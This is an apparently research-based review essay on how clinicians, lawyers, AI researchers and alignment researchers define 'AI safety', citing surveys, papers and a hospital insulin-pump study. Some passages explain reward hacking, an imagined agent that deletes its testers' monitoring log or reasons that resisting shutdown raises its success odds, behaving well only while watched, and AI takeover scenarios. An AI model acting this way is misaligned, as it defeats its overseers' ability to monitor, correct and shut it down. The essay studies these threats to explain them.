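# How professionals outside AI understand what making AI safe means

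## What is compared, and what the evidence can show

In its broadest sense, AI safety is work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Clinicians, lawyers, scientists and safety engineers use the term, usually about tools that have reached their own workplaces. Alignment researchers, who study how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also use the term. They are a small share of AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that only 21% of participants knew the term "instrumental convergence", which is the idea, basic to alignment research, that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. A poll of AI researchers is therefore a poor guide to what alignment researchers think.

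Specialists have not settled on a meaning either. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop gave definitions ranging from exact rules (a self-driving car never exceeds the speed limit) to "bad things do not happen". *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) states that no single concise definition exists. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, adds that systems are rarely safe in the abstract, because harms and the threshold for accepting them differ by sector.

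### One tool, three objections

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record, which a clinician then signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. Two AI models did most of the checking, with instructions to refute any suspected error they defensibly could, and the two clinicians who reviewed samples upheld 32 of 33 findings. At least one verified failure appeared in 31.3% of the notes. Many failures concerned allergies and medication. In another case, the clinician said during a telephone consultation that an examination was impossible, but the note included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash.

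A doctor would probably call this scribe unsafe because the next clinician may treat the patient based on a false record. A lawyer could accept the error rate and still object, asking whether the patient agreed to the recording and who pays if a wrong note leads to an injury. *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent* (Becker's Hospital Review) points to malpractice and regulatory risks as well as consent. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians remain responsible for the content of the note, regardless of who or what drafted it.

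An alignment researcher would want to know what goal the model learned in training. If developers rewarded notes that looked complete, the model may have learned to write notes that look complete, whether or not they are true. A more capable model with the same goal would write falsehoods that the doctor who signs the notes cannot spot.

These hypothetical reactions call for different remedies. A lower error rate would satisfy the doctor but do little for the lawyer, and it could make the alignment researcher more nervous. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the dangers of incompetent systems from those of highly competent ones, and notes that people who want to prevent an AI takeover may oppose a proposal because it makes systems more competent.

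### The basic terms

The definitions below mostly follow the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, and the engineering definitions in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023).

| Term | Plain meaning | Example with the scribe |
| --- | --- | --- |
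| Harm | Damage to people's lives, health, property or rights, or to the environment | A patient has a severe allergic reaction |
| Hazard | A condition or event that can lead to harm | The note leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | How often a missing allergy leads to a reaction, and how bad the reactions are |
| Alignment | Getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend | The model aims at a true record, as its developer wanted |
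| Misuse | Harm that people do with a system | A clinic uses the scribe to pad its notes and overbill |
| Catastrophic risk | The risk of harm on a very large scale, with human extinction or permanent loss of control as the extreme case | None that is obvious for a scribe on its own |

In these terms, Fox and colleagues counted hazards. Their study involved no real patients, so nobody was harmed. Estimating the risk to patients from the failure rate would require further evidence on how often clinicians catch the mistakes and what happens when they don't.

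Even with a figure for risk, someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Two people can agree on every number about a scribe and still disagree about whether it is safe, because they tolerate different risks.

Researchers also disagree about whether safety covers misuse. For Bengio and colleagues, a safe system is unlikely to cause harm through either malfunction or malicious use. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) excludes intentional harm from its definition. A criminal who uses a chatbot to plan an attack therefore exposes a safety problem only under the first definition. The meaning of alignment is similarly unsettled, because the goals could be those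 of the developer, the user or society as a whole. Anwar and colleagues choose the developer's.

### Aligned and harmful, misaligned and harmless

Neither alignment nor harmlessness guarantees the other. Anwar and colleagues define a system as aligned when it is trying to do what its developer intends, so an aligned system can still fail. For example, an AI scribe that aims to keep an accurate record but mishears "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty" is aligned by this definition, but its mistake may poison someone.

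Khlaaf makes a more general version of the point with a self-driving car. Under one rule, the car must take the appropriate lane before a turn. Under a separate safety rule, it must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that follows only the first rule meets its specification but can still cause a crash. An alignment researcher could reply that the designers also wanted no crashes, so the car does not do what they really intended. That seems fair for a car, but the reply is weaker when a user intends the harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that if future general-purpose AI reliably did what people wanted, this would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

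The opposite case would be a coding model that deletes the log its testers use to monitor it while it is being tested in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits its access to the outside world. The testers notice and end the run, and no harm results. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to act against human intentions, so the model already counts as misaligned, even though a hospital that measures safety by counting injured patients would record no injuries.

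### Manifest and operative concepts

People don't always follow the definition they would give if asked. *What Are We Talking About?* (Haslanger, 2005) illustrates this with a school rule. Officially, any pupil who arrives after the 8:25 bell is tardy. But Haslanger's son Isaac explained that "no one is ever tardy on Wednesdays", because the teacher kept the attendance sheet until after the first period that day and marked latecomers as present. The official rule is the manifest concept, the one people state and believe they follow. The operative concept is the rule that decides in practice who is marked tardy, and it was far more lenient on Wednesdays.

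In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the distinction to AI. They think many AI safety researchers would agree, if asked, that the field covers all harms from AI systems. But they argue that in practice the field often treats work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal and focuses on catastrophic risks from future systems. One of their examples is the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which opens with a definition broad enough to include any harm and then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risk.

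Much of this evidence consists of papers and mission statements, which are public and explicit. What the field funds and publishes would be a stronger guide to the concept of safety it uses in practice, but still an imperfect one. A conference might reject papers on bias because another conference specialises in them, even if its organisers regard bias as a safety problem.

A survey respondent who answers "What does safe AI mean to you?" reports a manifest concept. To find the operative concept, a researcher has to present cases and ask which count as safe, or watch what people approve and refuse at work. Haslanger also warns that a group may have several competing concepts and that a few articulate speakers can hide this, so an inquiry needs people who have different relations to the thing being studied. For scribes, that would mean asking the patient and the hospital's insurer as well as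 the doctor.

### Worries, requirements and meanings

Studies of professionals and AI often collect worries about AI, which are not the same as views about safety. For example, Medical Economics reports a concern that AI scribes may, over time, reduce junior clinicians' chances to build their reasoning skills. A doctor can share that concern and still consider the scribe safe for today's patients.

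What professionals require of an AI tool can also differ from what they mean by "safe". A hospital may insist on a data-storage agreement before it buys an AI scribe, as it would for any software, without thinking that the agreement makes the notes safer. A requirement can also fall short of what the person means by "safe". Many clinicians would presumably demand the right to correct a draft, but they would not consider a scribe safe if it recorded examinations that never happened, even if they could edit its notes.

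One way to separate the three is to ask whether the person would still call the tool safe if the worry remained or the requirement were dropped. If so, that worry or requirement was never part of the meaning. Few studies let a reader apply this test, and ordinary speech makes the answer unclear. TechTarget quotes a speaker, Andrews, on AI scribes: "I think safe use really involves having clear, documented consent with patients". Without a follow-up question, a reader can't tell whether Andrews is defining safety, so that recording without consent is unsafe even if every note is perfect, or giving a condition that Andrews would set for any responsible hospital.

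### What surveys, interviews and documents can show

A survey measures what share of a sample chose each answer. Those shares are needed to tell a common view from a rare one, but they depend on the wording and the options. If a questionnaire lists ten concerns and leaves out legal responsibility, no lawyer can choose it. Technical terms can also distort the results if respondents don't know them. In the survey of AI experts above, only 8% had heard of "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal about which human values an AI should follow, so a question that used the phrase would mostly have measured who had heard of it.

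Interviews show why professionals hold their views. An interviewer can ask a clinician why an omission matters more than an awkward sentence, and can notice when the clinician shifts from talking about patients to talking about lawsuits. But samples are usually small and often made up of volunteers, so if 12 of 20 interviewees mention privacy, researchers can't conclude that 60% of the profession cares about it.

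Discourse studies examine how people use a word in documents such as research papers, policies and professional guidance. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), for instance, analyses a large body of research to see how separate work on safety is from work on ethics. Documents are better evidence of the operative concept than questionnaires are, because people write them in the course of their jobs rather than in answer to a researcher. But people also write them for an audience, so a company's safety policy may reveal more about what the company wants regulators to read than about how its engineers make decisions.

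### Why separate studies are hard to compare

No published study appears to have put the same question about safety to clinicians, lawyers, scientists, safety engineers and alignment researchers. Any comparison has to combine separate samples who answered different questions. Research on scribes shows how misleading this can be, even when the subject is countable errors. Medical Economics describes an evaluation in which 94.7% of 356 notes were free of significant errors, while Fox and colleagues found a 31.3% failure rate. The product in the first evaluation may be no better, because physicians judged their own notes and the figure covers only significant errors. Fox and colleagues also replaced a strict review instruction with a lenient one, changing nothing else, and the share of suspected errors that counted as verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and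 97% of the sampled notes had a failure.

Opinions are less definite than errors, so the wording of a question probably affects reports of them at least as much. If 70% of doctors in one survey "have concerns" about accuracy and 40% of lawyers in another rank accuracy first, this does not show that doctors care more, because the questions differ. Large differences in the reasons groups give, repeated across several studies, are better evidence than differences in percentages.

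Surveys of busy professionals often have low response rates, which is another reason to doubt their results, and some publications do not report the rates. People with strong feelings about AI, for or against, are more likely to reply, and they may also hold unusual views about what safety is.

The dates of the studies also matter, because the fieldwork runs from 2019 to 2026 and AI systems changed enormously in that time. One measure of this change is a model's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, defines this as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. The time horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, from February 2019, and about four minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above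 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

At the end of 2026, AI systems work as agents that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They are strongest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and weaker where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's tasks are mostly software work, so its time horizon does not measure how good AI has become at medicine or law.

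Respondents in fieldwork done before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 mostly had in mind narrow tools such as image classifiers or document search. Those in studies from 2023 and 2024 mostly used chatbots for one question at a time. Only fieldwork from about 2025 onward can reflect much experience with agents, and even then many respondents will not have used one.

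## What alignment researchers mean by AI safety

Alignment researchers usually use "AI safety" to mean preventing a disaster in which a capable AI system acts on goals its makers did not intend and causes damage too large to undo.

For alignment researchers, safety problems lie in the system rather than in the person using it. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the field began with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned their worries into five technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure, as when an AI scribe learns to write notes that only look complete. Another is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. All five concern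 what the system does, so none covers a fraudster whose chatbot works as designed. This focus may also affect which methods researchers choose. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and found that the technical ones tended to value research with human subjects less than the others did.

The size of the worst outcome matters as much as its cause. Someone who sees a 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive should expect, on average, about 80 million deaths. That figure leaves out future generations, which matter greatly to many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The movement has strongly influenced the field. A researcher can therefore regard a biased hiring tool as a real injustice and still leave it to others to address. The estimate of 80 million deaths depends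 on the 1% probability, which nobody can measure.

Alignment researchers also care most about systems that do not exist yet. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. A model that breaks its instructions once in ten thousand tasks may be tolerable for drafting emails, while one that does so a tenth as often may still be intolerable for running a power grid. On this view, the overall danger could grow even if every new model did better than the last on every test.

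### Instrumental convergence

The main theoretical reason for expecting trouble from future systems is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would benefit from many of the same things. Suppose a company gives one AI agent the goal of designing a cheaper battery and another the goal of cutting hospital waiting times. Both agents would do better with more computing power, more money and access to more systems, and both would probably fail if engineers switched them off halfway.

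Suppose the battery agent estimates an 80% chance of success if it keeps running and a 5% chance if it is shut down, because someone else might design the battery. Avoiding shutdown then raises its chance of success by 75 percentage points, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The same reasoning applies, with different numbers, to the hospital agent and to an agent with almost any goal that takes time to reach.

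This gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, resistance may be likely to fail, or training may have taught the agent to accept shutdown. The argument also applies only to a system that plans ahead, understands its situation well enough to see a shutdown coming, and has some means of preventing it. Two of the 17 AI safety experts McLean interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) stressed that only systems with enough agency are worrying, since a language model by itself has no long-term goals.

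Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise researchers' argument that AI could lead to catastrophe. As AI systems become more capable, they will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision. Training can give a system the wrong goal, either because the reward was badly specified or because the system learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Many wrong goals would give the system a reason to accumulate resources, which would put it in conflict with people. Researchers don't need to know which wrong goal a system will have to make this argument, so they can make it long before any accident happens.

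It also explains why a clean record reassures alignment researchers less than it would most people. A weak system could not seize control even if it had a reason to. A stronger one with the goal of avoiding retraining would have a reason to behave well while people were watching. Researchers may also be unable to make AI safer by learning from its failures, as engineers did with early aircraft. McLean's write-up warns that an error in the first system with human-level general abilities could cause a global disaster.

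People should be wary of an argument that is hard to refute because an AI's good behaviour barely counts as evidence against it. Nine of McLean's interviewees thought the field relied too much on certain kinds of theoretical argument. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, also doubted the mechanism, because today's models get their abilities mostly from huge amounts of training data, so a model that seeks power may have learned to do so from humans. Changing the training data might remove behaviour learned that way, but it would do less about a system that works out the value of power for itself.

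### The case for a broad field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the narrow meaning the Catastrophic Conception, and they want researchers to give it up. Under their alternative, the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This definition is broad, but it excludes a study of whether an authority has the right to use an algorithm at all, or of what explanation it owes a person whose loan application it rejected, if the study doesn't aim to reduce harm. Work on justice for people whom AI has already harmed also mostly has other aims.

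Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote researchers in the field to show that its working concept of AI safety is narrower. Researchers from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined machine learning safety with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". A 2024 paper led by David Dalrymple described "The AI Safety Problem" as the threat that advanced AI could end the human species or permanently disempower it. The quotation from Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, is weaker evidence. He wrote about "AGI safety", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Harding and Kirk-Giannini read this as a name for the whole field, but a writer would also use the phrase to refer to just one part of it. Sam Bowman is a better example, because he used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably while admitting that "AI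 safety" could mean other things.

They then ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the accepted examples of AI safety research belong together and whether it would help reduce harm.

Their argument about explanation starts from the variety of work accepted as AI safety. Some philosophers ask whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, while some engineers build detectors for unusual inputs. On the Safety Conception, both belong to one field because both aim to reduce harm. The Catastrophic Conception has difficulty explaining why the engineers' work belongs, since most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For instance, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained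 both.

To compare how well each concept would reduce harm, they imagine a research community organised around each one. The broad community ranks every project by how much harm it can expect to prevent. The catastrophic community ranks only projects about future catastrophes, so it excludes some good projects before comparing them. They make a similar complaint about treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They also expect the catastrophic community to gatekeep. If two teams ran similar experiments on an existing model, and only one claimed that its results would carry over to future systems, the community would count only that team's work as safety research, even though the claim is a separate assumption that adds nothing to the experiment. Finally, companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

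This leads to three practical recommendations: work on social harms should appear at the same conferences as work on catastrophes, AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and safety funders should be open to projects that never mention existential risk.

### The reply for a narrow field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention if AI safety were a broad field. They answer that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority. It would have to earn priority by preventing more harm than the alternatives, which they suspect it doesn't do.

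That answer assumes people can judge the merits fairly, which their own paper gives reason to doubt. They point out that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. A committee can find out within weeks whether a new filter halves the hate speech a model produces, but it has no comparable way to check whether a theory of shutdown will prevent a takeover in ten years. If the two projects compete for the same budget, the filter will usually look better, even if the theory would prevent more harm in expectation. A separate field lets people work on projects whose value is hard to demonstrate.

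The comparison between imagined communities has a related weakness, because it assumes that all three rank projects perfectly by their expected effect on harm. The broad community was bound to win, since the other two differ only in having a restriction, which cannot improve a perfect ranking. Real committees rank badly, and a restriction can help them if it offsets a known bias. Whether this one does depends on how strongly reviewers favour what they can measure, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence on that.

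This is a decent argument for having a separate field, but a poor one for calling that field "AI safety". Cancer researchers specialise for good reasons, but they don't call their speciality "medicine". "Alignment" looks like the obvious narrower name. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* says people invented the term for the hard technical problem of existential safety, which is how to build an AI system you can trust not to act against you. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would not accept this compromise, because they oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name. That part of their case seems weaker, since researchers in two fields with different names can still share methods and read each other's papers.

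History supports more than one claim to the word "safety". Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* says that for most of a decade a small group used "AI safety" to mean catastrophic risks, while people who studied algorithmic bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. The article warns that a wider meaning could lead conservatives to equate safety with "woke AI". But Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the much older usage in safety science and count existential risk as one of the later additions.

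### Disagreement among safety experts

McLean's interviews from March 2023 to February 2024 show how people in the field saw it around the time of GPT-4's release. McLean asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how the field might prevent one and what mistakes it had made. McLean didn't ask what safety means and assumed that interviews about AI safety would be about existential risk, which is some evidence that people in the field understood the term that way.

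The interviewees agreed less than that framing might suggest. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned system seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily doubt it, because McLean counted only the views that came up in conversation. Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the story, said that AI systems had not turned out to be literal-minded genies, since a language model usually understands what a person wants from a few words. Turner thought a takeover was possible but would happen because a human asked for it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and was more worried about permanent, extreme inequality, at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that society would hand banking and law to AI systems that cannot follow social and legal rules, and that people would then stop trusting those institutions.

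In Belrose's main scenario, every AI system might do exactly what its owner wants. These experts all worried about very large harms, but some did not attribute the failure to a system's goals.

The sample could understate disagreement in both directions. McLean chose interviewees partly for diversity of opinion, but all of them had at least some sympathy with the idea that AI is an existential risk. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential early organisation in the field, was available, although several interviewees criticised it.

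A newer survey comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median estimate for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Some of that spread comes from the wording, since even leaders who agree that safety is about the worst outcomes do not fully agree on which outcomes those are. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Others did not count a future as disempowerment if AI systems ran it according to human values.

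The organisers also asked where the community should direct more or less effort. The clearest preference was for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, with 43 of the 59 respondents in favour. Respondents very slightly favoured less work on takeover by misaligned AI, the traditional core of the field (an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2), though those who expected AGI by 2032 favoured more. These leaders may still be worried about misalignment, because the question was about changes to current efforts and misalignment may already get the largest share. Some also answered after reading an agenda and memos that emphasised human takeover. Still, a dictator whose AI obeys every order has an aligned system. If the field's leaders regard that as one of its central problems, then "AI safety" is becoming less tied to systems having the wrong goals,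 though it is still about very large future harms.

Safety researchers also disagree about how well alignment is going. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another of McLean's interviewees, quit an AI safety job because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso thinks current strategies will be enough. Dalrymple, who led the 2024 paper on "The AI Safety Problem", cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment. Both researchers could change their minds this much about how likely the disaster is without changing what they mean by safety.

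### AI researchers at large

Among AI researchers as a whole, few name alignment as their greatest worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey run from University College London in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted each of the 3,718 written answers into up to three categories.

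Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, and alignment and control in 4.0%. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%) were all more common. Adding the answers about advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears to the first two categories brings their total to 12% at most.

The respondents may not be typical, because O'Donovan and colleagues analysed responses from 4.3% of the people invited. They give a response rate of 7.6%, but that figure matches the share of people who started the survey.

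A question that asks for "one thing" also understates concern, because the answer leaves out a person's second-greatest worry. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction might still write "misinformation" because they had just watched it spread during an election.

Asking for a probability gives a very different impression. McLean cites a survey in which 2,704 machine learning researchers gave a median chance of 5% that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object to such questions because they treat researchers as forecasters and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They have a point, since mentioning extinction makes respondents think of it. Their own question avoids that problem but records only each respondent's top concern. The 3% and the 5% are compatible, but we can't tell from either what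 the respondents mean by "safe".

The definition of a catastrophe can matter just as much. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But "catastrophic" included financial damage above $100 billion and the collapse of privacy norms, as well as more than a million deaths. Most alignment researchers would probably not see a $100 billion loss as something their field exists to prevent.

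Expectations about future systems seem to explain part of the gap between alignment researchers and others. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Existential risk or alignment was rarely the top worry even among those who agreed, about 5% of whom wrote about it, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

Severin Field surveyed a much smaller group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, with 111 responses from about 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference. Of the respondents, 78% according to the abstract, or 77% according to the results table, agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but that statement is easy to agree with. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least about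 a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

The abstract also contains a more serious error, stating that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In fact, 21% said they knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The 8% figure for coherent extrapolated volition is likewise the share who knew it well or fairly well. Experts can also accept the idea behind a term they don't know, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

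The average answers show where the groups part ways, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
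| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups give similar answers on whether the drives will emerge but very different answers on whether an off switch would deal with them. This suggests that they disagree less about instrumental convergence than about whether people could stop a system that had such drives. The safety researchers' averages call for caution, though, because they probably come from only seven people: every average Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also taken part in the same fellowship.

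Field suspects that scepticism about AI risk comes partly from not knowing the research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation). The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

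Field tested whether arguments change minds. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk, read a randomly assigned text and rated the statements again. The four texts were an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment; Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mainly about other technologies; a vivid, alarming near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and, for comparison, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shifts were not statistically significant, and Aschenbrenner's scenario shifted opinions no more than the WIRED article did. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only large effects. A short text might still change some minds,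 but we can't tell from Field's data which one would.

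## Clinicians: no avoidable harm to patients in real use

Clinicians consider an AI tool safe if patients come to no avoidable harm when particular staff use it in a particular place, provided someone keeps monitoring it and someone answers for what goes wrong. Clinicians tend to mention these conditions separately, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

The emphasis on staff and place is clearest in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, an opinion article for clinicians by Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024). They argue that safety is a property of the way people use software, not of the software itself. They imagine a company that offers a hospital a tool for spotting patients whose condition is getting worse. The tool is as accurate as clinicians, regulators have approved it, and other hospitals already use it. But simpler systems already identify many of these patients, and staff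 do not always step up treatment in response. If the main problem is that staff do not respond, a more accurate alarm may leave patients no safer, even though nothing is wrong with the software.

A tool can also become less safe after a hospital buys it. A change in the mix of patients may reduce the model's accuracy, or staff may start to diagnose with a tool that regulators approved only for screening. Habli and colleagues also mention software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, which could fail on unfamiliar accents. A hospital would discover most of these problems only by monitoring the tool in use, so approval before sale is not enough.

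None of this involves the model's goals. An alignment researcher who heard about the useless alarm would probably say that the software worked and blame the hospital for the failure.

Hospital executives also judge safety by more than the software itself. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*, six chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software, explained their rules. Amer Saati of Adventist Health said that safety "isn’t just about accuracy; it’s about accountability". Neal Chawla of WakeMed said the hospital had always kept a human between the AI and the patient. These statements show how the executives think about safety, but the procedures they mention are better evidence of what their hospitals do. WakeMed starts with small pilots among engaged clinicians, and Valley Health System makes vendors answer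 a questionnaire about bias, retraining and hallucinations (false content that a model presents as fact).

### What American physicians ask for

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026 how important each of 21 features would be in getting them to adopt AI tools. "Augmented intelligence" is the association's preferred name for AI. Of those who answered, 88% gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 to having a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time, and 86% did the same for assurances about data privacy. Slightly more physicians gave the top score to privacy (70%) than to validation (66%).

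These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A majority rated 19 of the 21 features important, so physicians gave that rating readily. The item that scored 88% also combines safety, efficacy, outside validation and monitoring, so we can't tell which of them the physicians had in mind. The question was about adoption, so the answers are requirements for adoption rather than definitions of safety. The low scores are more interesting. Only 48% cared much whether leaders in their practice or specialty recommended the tool, and 44% whether other physicians they knew used it.

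Another question forced physicians to choose, by asking them to rank seven regulatory actions that might increase their trust in AI.

| Regulatory action | Average rank (1 = most important) |
| --- | --- |
| Clear liability frameworks | 3.0 |
| Monitoring after release, including reports of adverse events | 3.4 |
| More oversight of AI medical devices | 3.6 |
| More oversight of AI tools that are not medical devices | 4.1 |
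| Rules for insurers that use AI to decide which care is necessary | 4.4 |
| More requirements for patient consent | 4.7 |
| More requirements to tell patients about AI use | 4.8 |

Liability (legal responsibility for harm) was the top choice of 31% of physicians, about twice the share that random ranking would produce. The list contained only things a regulator could do. A physician who puts patients first could still rank liability first, because a hospital can test a tool itself, but only legislators and courts can settle who pays when it injures someone. Consent ranked low, although Andrews, speaking to TechTarget, had treated it as part of safe use.

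In the association's detailed results, 72% of the physicians surveyed used at least one AI application in their practice. Another 9% were unsure which ones their practice offered, and the association adds the two groups to get 81% for "awareness or use". Its summary, however, states that over 80% "currently use AI in a professional context", and press reports also blur how many physicians use AI. Much of the use is reading and paperwork. Of the respondents, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis. Many respondents were therefore probably thinking of tools whose mistakes a physician can catch before they reach a patient.

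If clinical judgement is what stops an AI tool's errors, the same tool becomes less safe as physicians' judgement gets worse. In the survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned that AI will erode skills. Seventy per cent were somewhat or very concerned about students and residents (doctors in specialist training), but only 28% about themselves.

### An insulin pump that adjusts itself

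In *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what clinicians imagine going wrong by interviewing people and describing a hypothetical machine to them. Between May and November 2019, they spoke to 26 people: four former intensive care patients and 13 staff from one English hospital, plus five technology developers and four regulators.

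The scenario involved a 68-year-old diabetic with sepsis who needed insulin through a drip. With an ordinary pump, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, starts the infusion and adjusts the rate as the patient's blood sugar changes. The most advanced version of the imaginary pump would choose the treatment protocol, measure blood sugar continuously and adjust the rate on its own within set limits.

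One intensive care nurse objected that "sometimes it isn't just numbers", because a nurse can look at a patient and know that the day will end badly. The same nurse doubted that automating the pump would save more than seconds, since nurses check pumps while doing other things for the patient. Automation would also remove one of the times a nurse looks at the patient.

A member of the education staff asked when the pump would stop adjusting the dose itself and call for help. Suppose it has already reached four millilitres an hour, the top of its planned range, and after 15 minutes the patient's blood sugar is still 25, which is very high. The pump could go up to six, eight or twelve, or it could alert someone. Clinicians wanted alerts and a manual override for such moments. Alignment researchers also worry about systems that fail to hand back control when they should, though nobody at the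 hospital suspected that the pump would try to keep it.

An extra alarm that its designer sees as a safety feature may make a ward more dangerous. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that one intensive care professional can face more than 1,000 alarms in a shift, and staff who hear that many start to respond late or not at all.

Another nurse imagined having to explain a death to a coroner after a pump had failed to deliver a drug and not reported the failure. The nurse did not expect "the pump didn't tell me" to work as a defence: "It's my pin number, it's still my patient." (The PIN is a British nurse's registration number.)

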